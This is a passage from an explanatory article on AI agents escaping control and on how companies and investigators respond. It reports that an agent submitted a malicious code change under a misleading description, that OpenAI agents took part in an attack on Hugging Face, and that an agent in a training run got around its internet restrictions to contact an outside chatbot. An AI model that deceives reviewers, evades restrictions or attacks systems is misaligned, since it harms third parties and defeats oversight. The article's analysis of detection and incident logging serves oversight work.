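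People can also stop an agent when its work needs their approval. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected malicious code. Maintainers don't have to act faster than the agent, because a change has no effect until they accept it, but they do have to read the code and see through any false description. Greenblatt describes an agent that wrote a malicious change and gave it a misleading description, one of the worst cases of deception the investigators found.

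#### The pauses in training

After the attack, OpenAI isolated the internal model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI said the delays had been costly. It restarted the run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

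These pauses are the best evidence that companies can put control ahead of speed, though Gwern's argument about competition gives reason to doubt it. OpenAI delayed its most important work without being forced to. But the warnings in May did not lead to a pause, and OpenAI acted after a public attack on another company, when continuing might have harmed it more than pausing.

Pausing training is a different kind of control from stopping an agent in the middle of an attack. A pause gives people weeks to think, but it can't undo what the agents have already done. The SEC's action against Knight, which came 14 months after the loss, had the same limitation.

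OpenAI soon had to pause again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and made the incident public within five days, much faster than it had dealt with the warnings in May. It then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

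The company that could prevent a loss of control isn't always the one harmed by it. Knight lost $460 million of its own money and then paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). After the July attack, Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers and replace its passwords because of another company's test. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law on computer crime. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

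### Uneventful runs and undetected failures

These cases show that devices can act before their users stop them, but not how often, because nobody reports the times an agent does nothing wrong. The Hugging Face case does include a rough total of "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, then at most 6 per cent used the message board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack. These figures are hard to interpret, because an agent that never found the board had no chance to refuse.

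Trading has better records, so regulators could look for earlier sales like the one that set off the Flash Crash. In the 12 months before the crash, they found only two single-day sales of E-Mini contracts that were at least as large. Without such records, someone who had heard only of the crash might think that large automatic sales usually cause crashes, or that nobody had tried such a sale before.

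Undetected failures make serious failures look rarer than they are. In late July OpenAI said that it had found no other activity of the same severity or scale, according to Fortune (2026). At that point the Medicare portal case, which dated from June, had not yet come to light. If ten serious failures become public in a year, but companies detect only half of all such failures and disclose a fifth of those they detect, the actual number is a hundred.

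Disclosure also makes honest companies look worse than secretive ones. Wijk and colleagues write that they kept this in mind while preparing their report, because harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined and could remove confidential information. The investigators say the report notes any other removals important to their conclusions.

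The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. A log would give a better count of the failures companies notice. To estimate the others, somebody would have to closely examine randomly chosen runs, including uneventful ones. If an investigator checked 3,000 runs and found no serious failure, she could be 95 per cent confident that such failures occur in fewer than about one run in 1,000. A company that launched 30,000 agents could still expect up to 30 serious failures.
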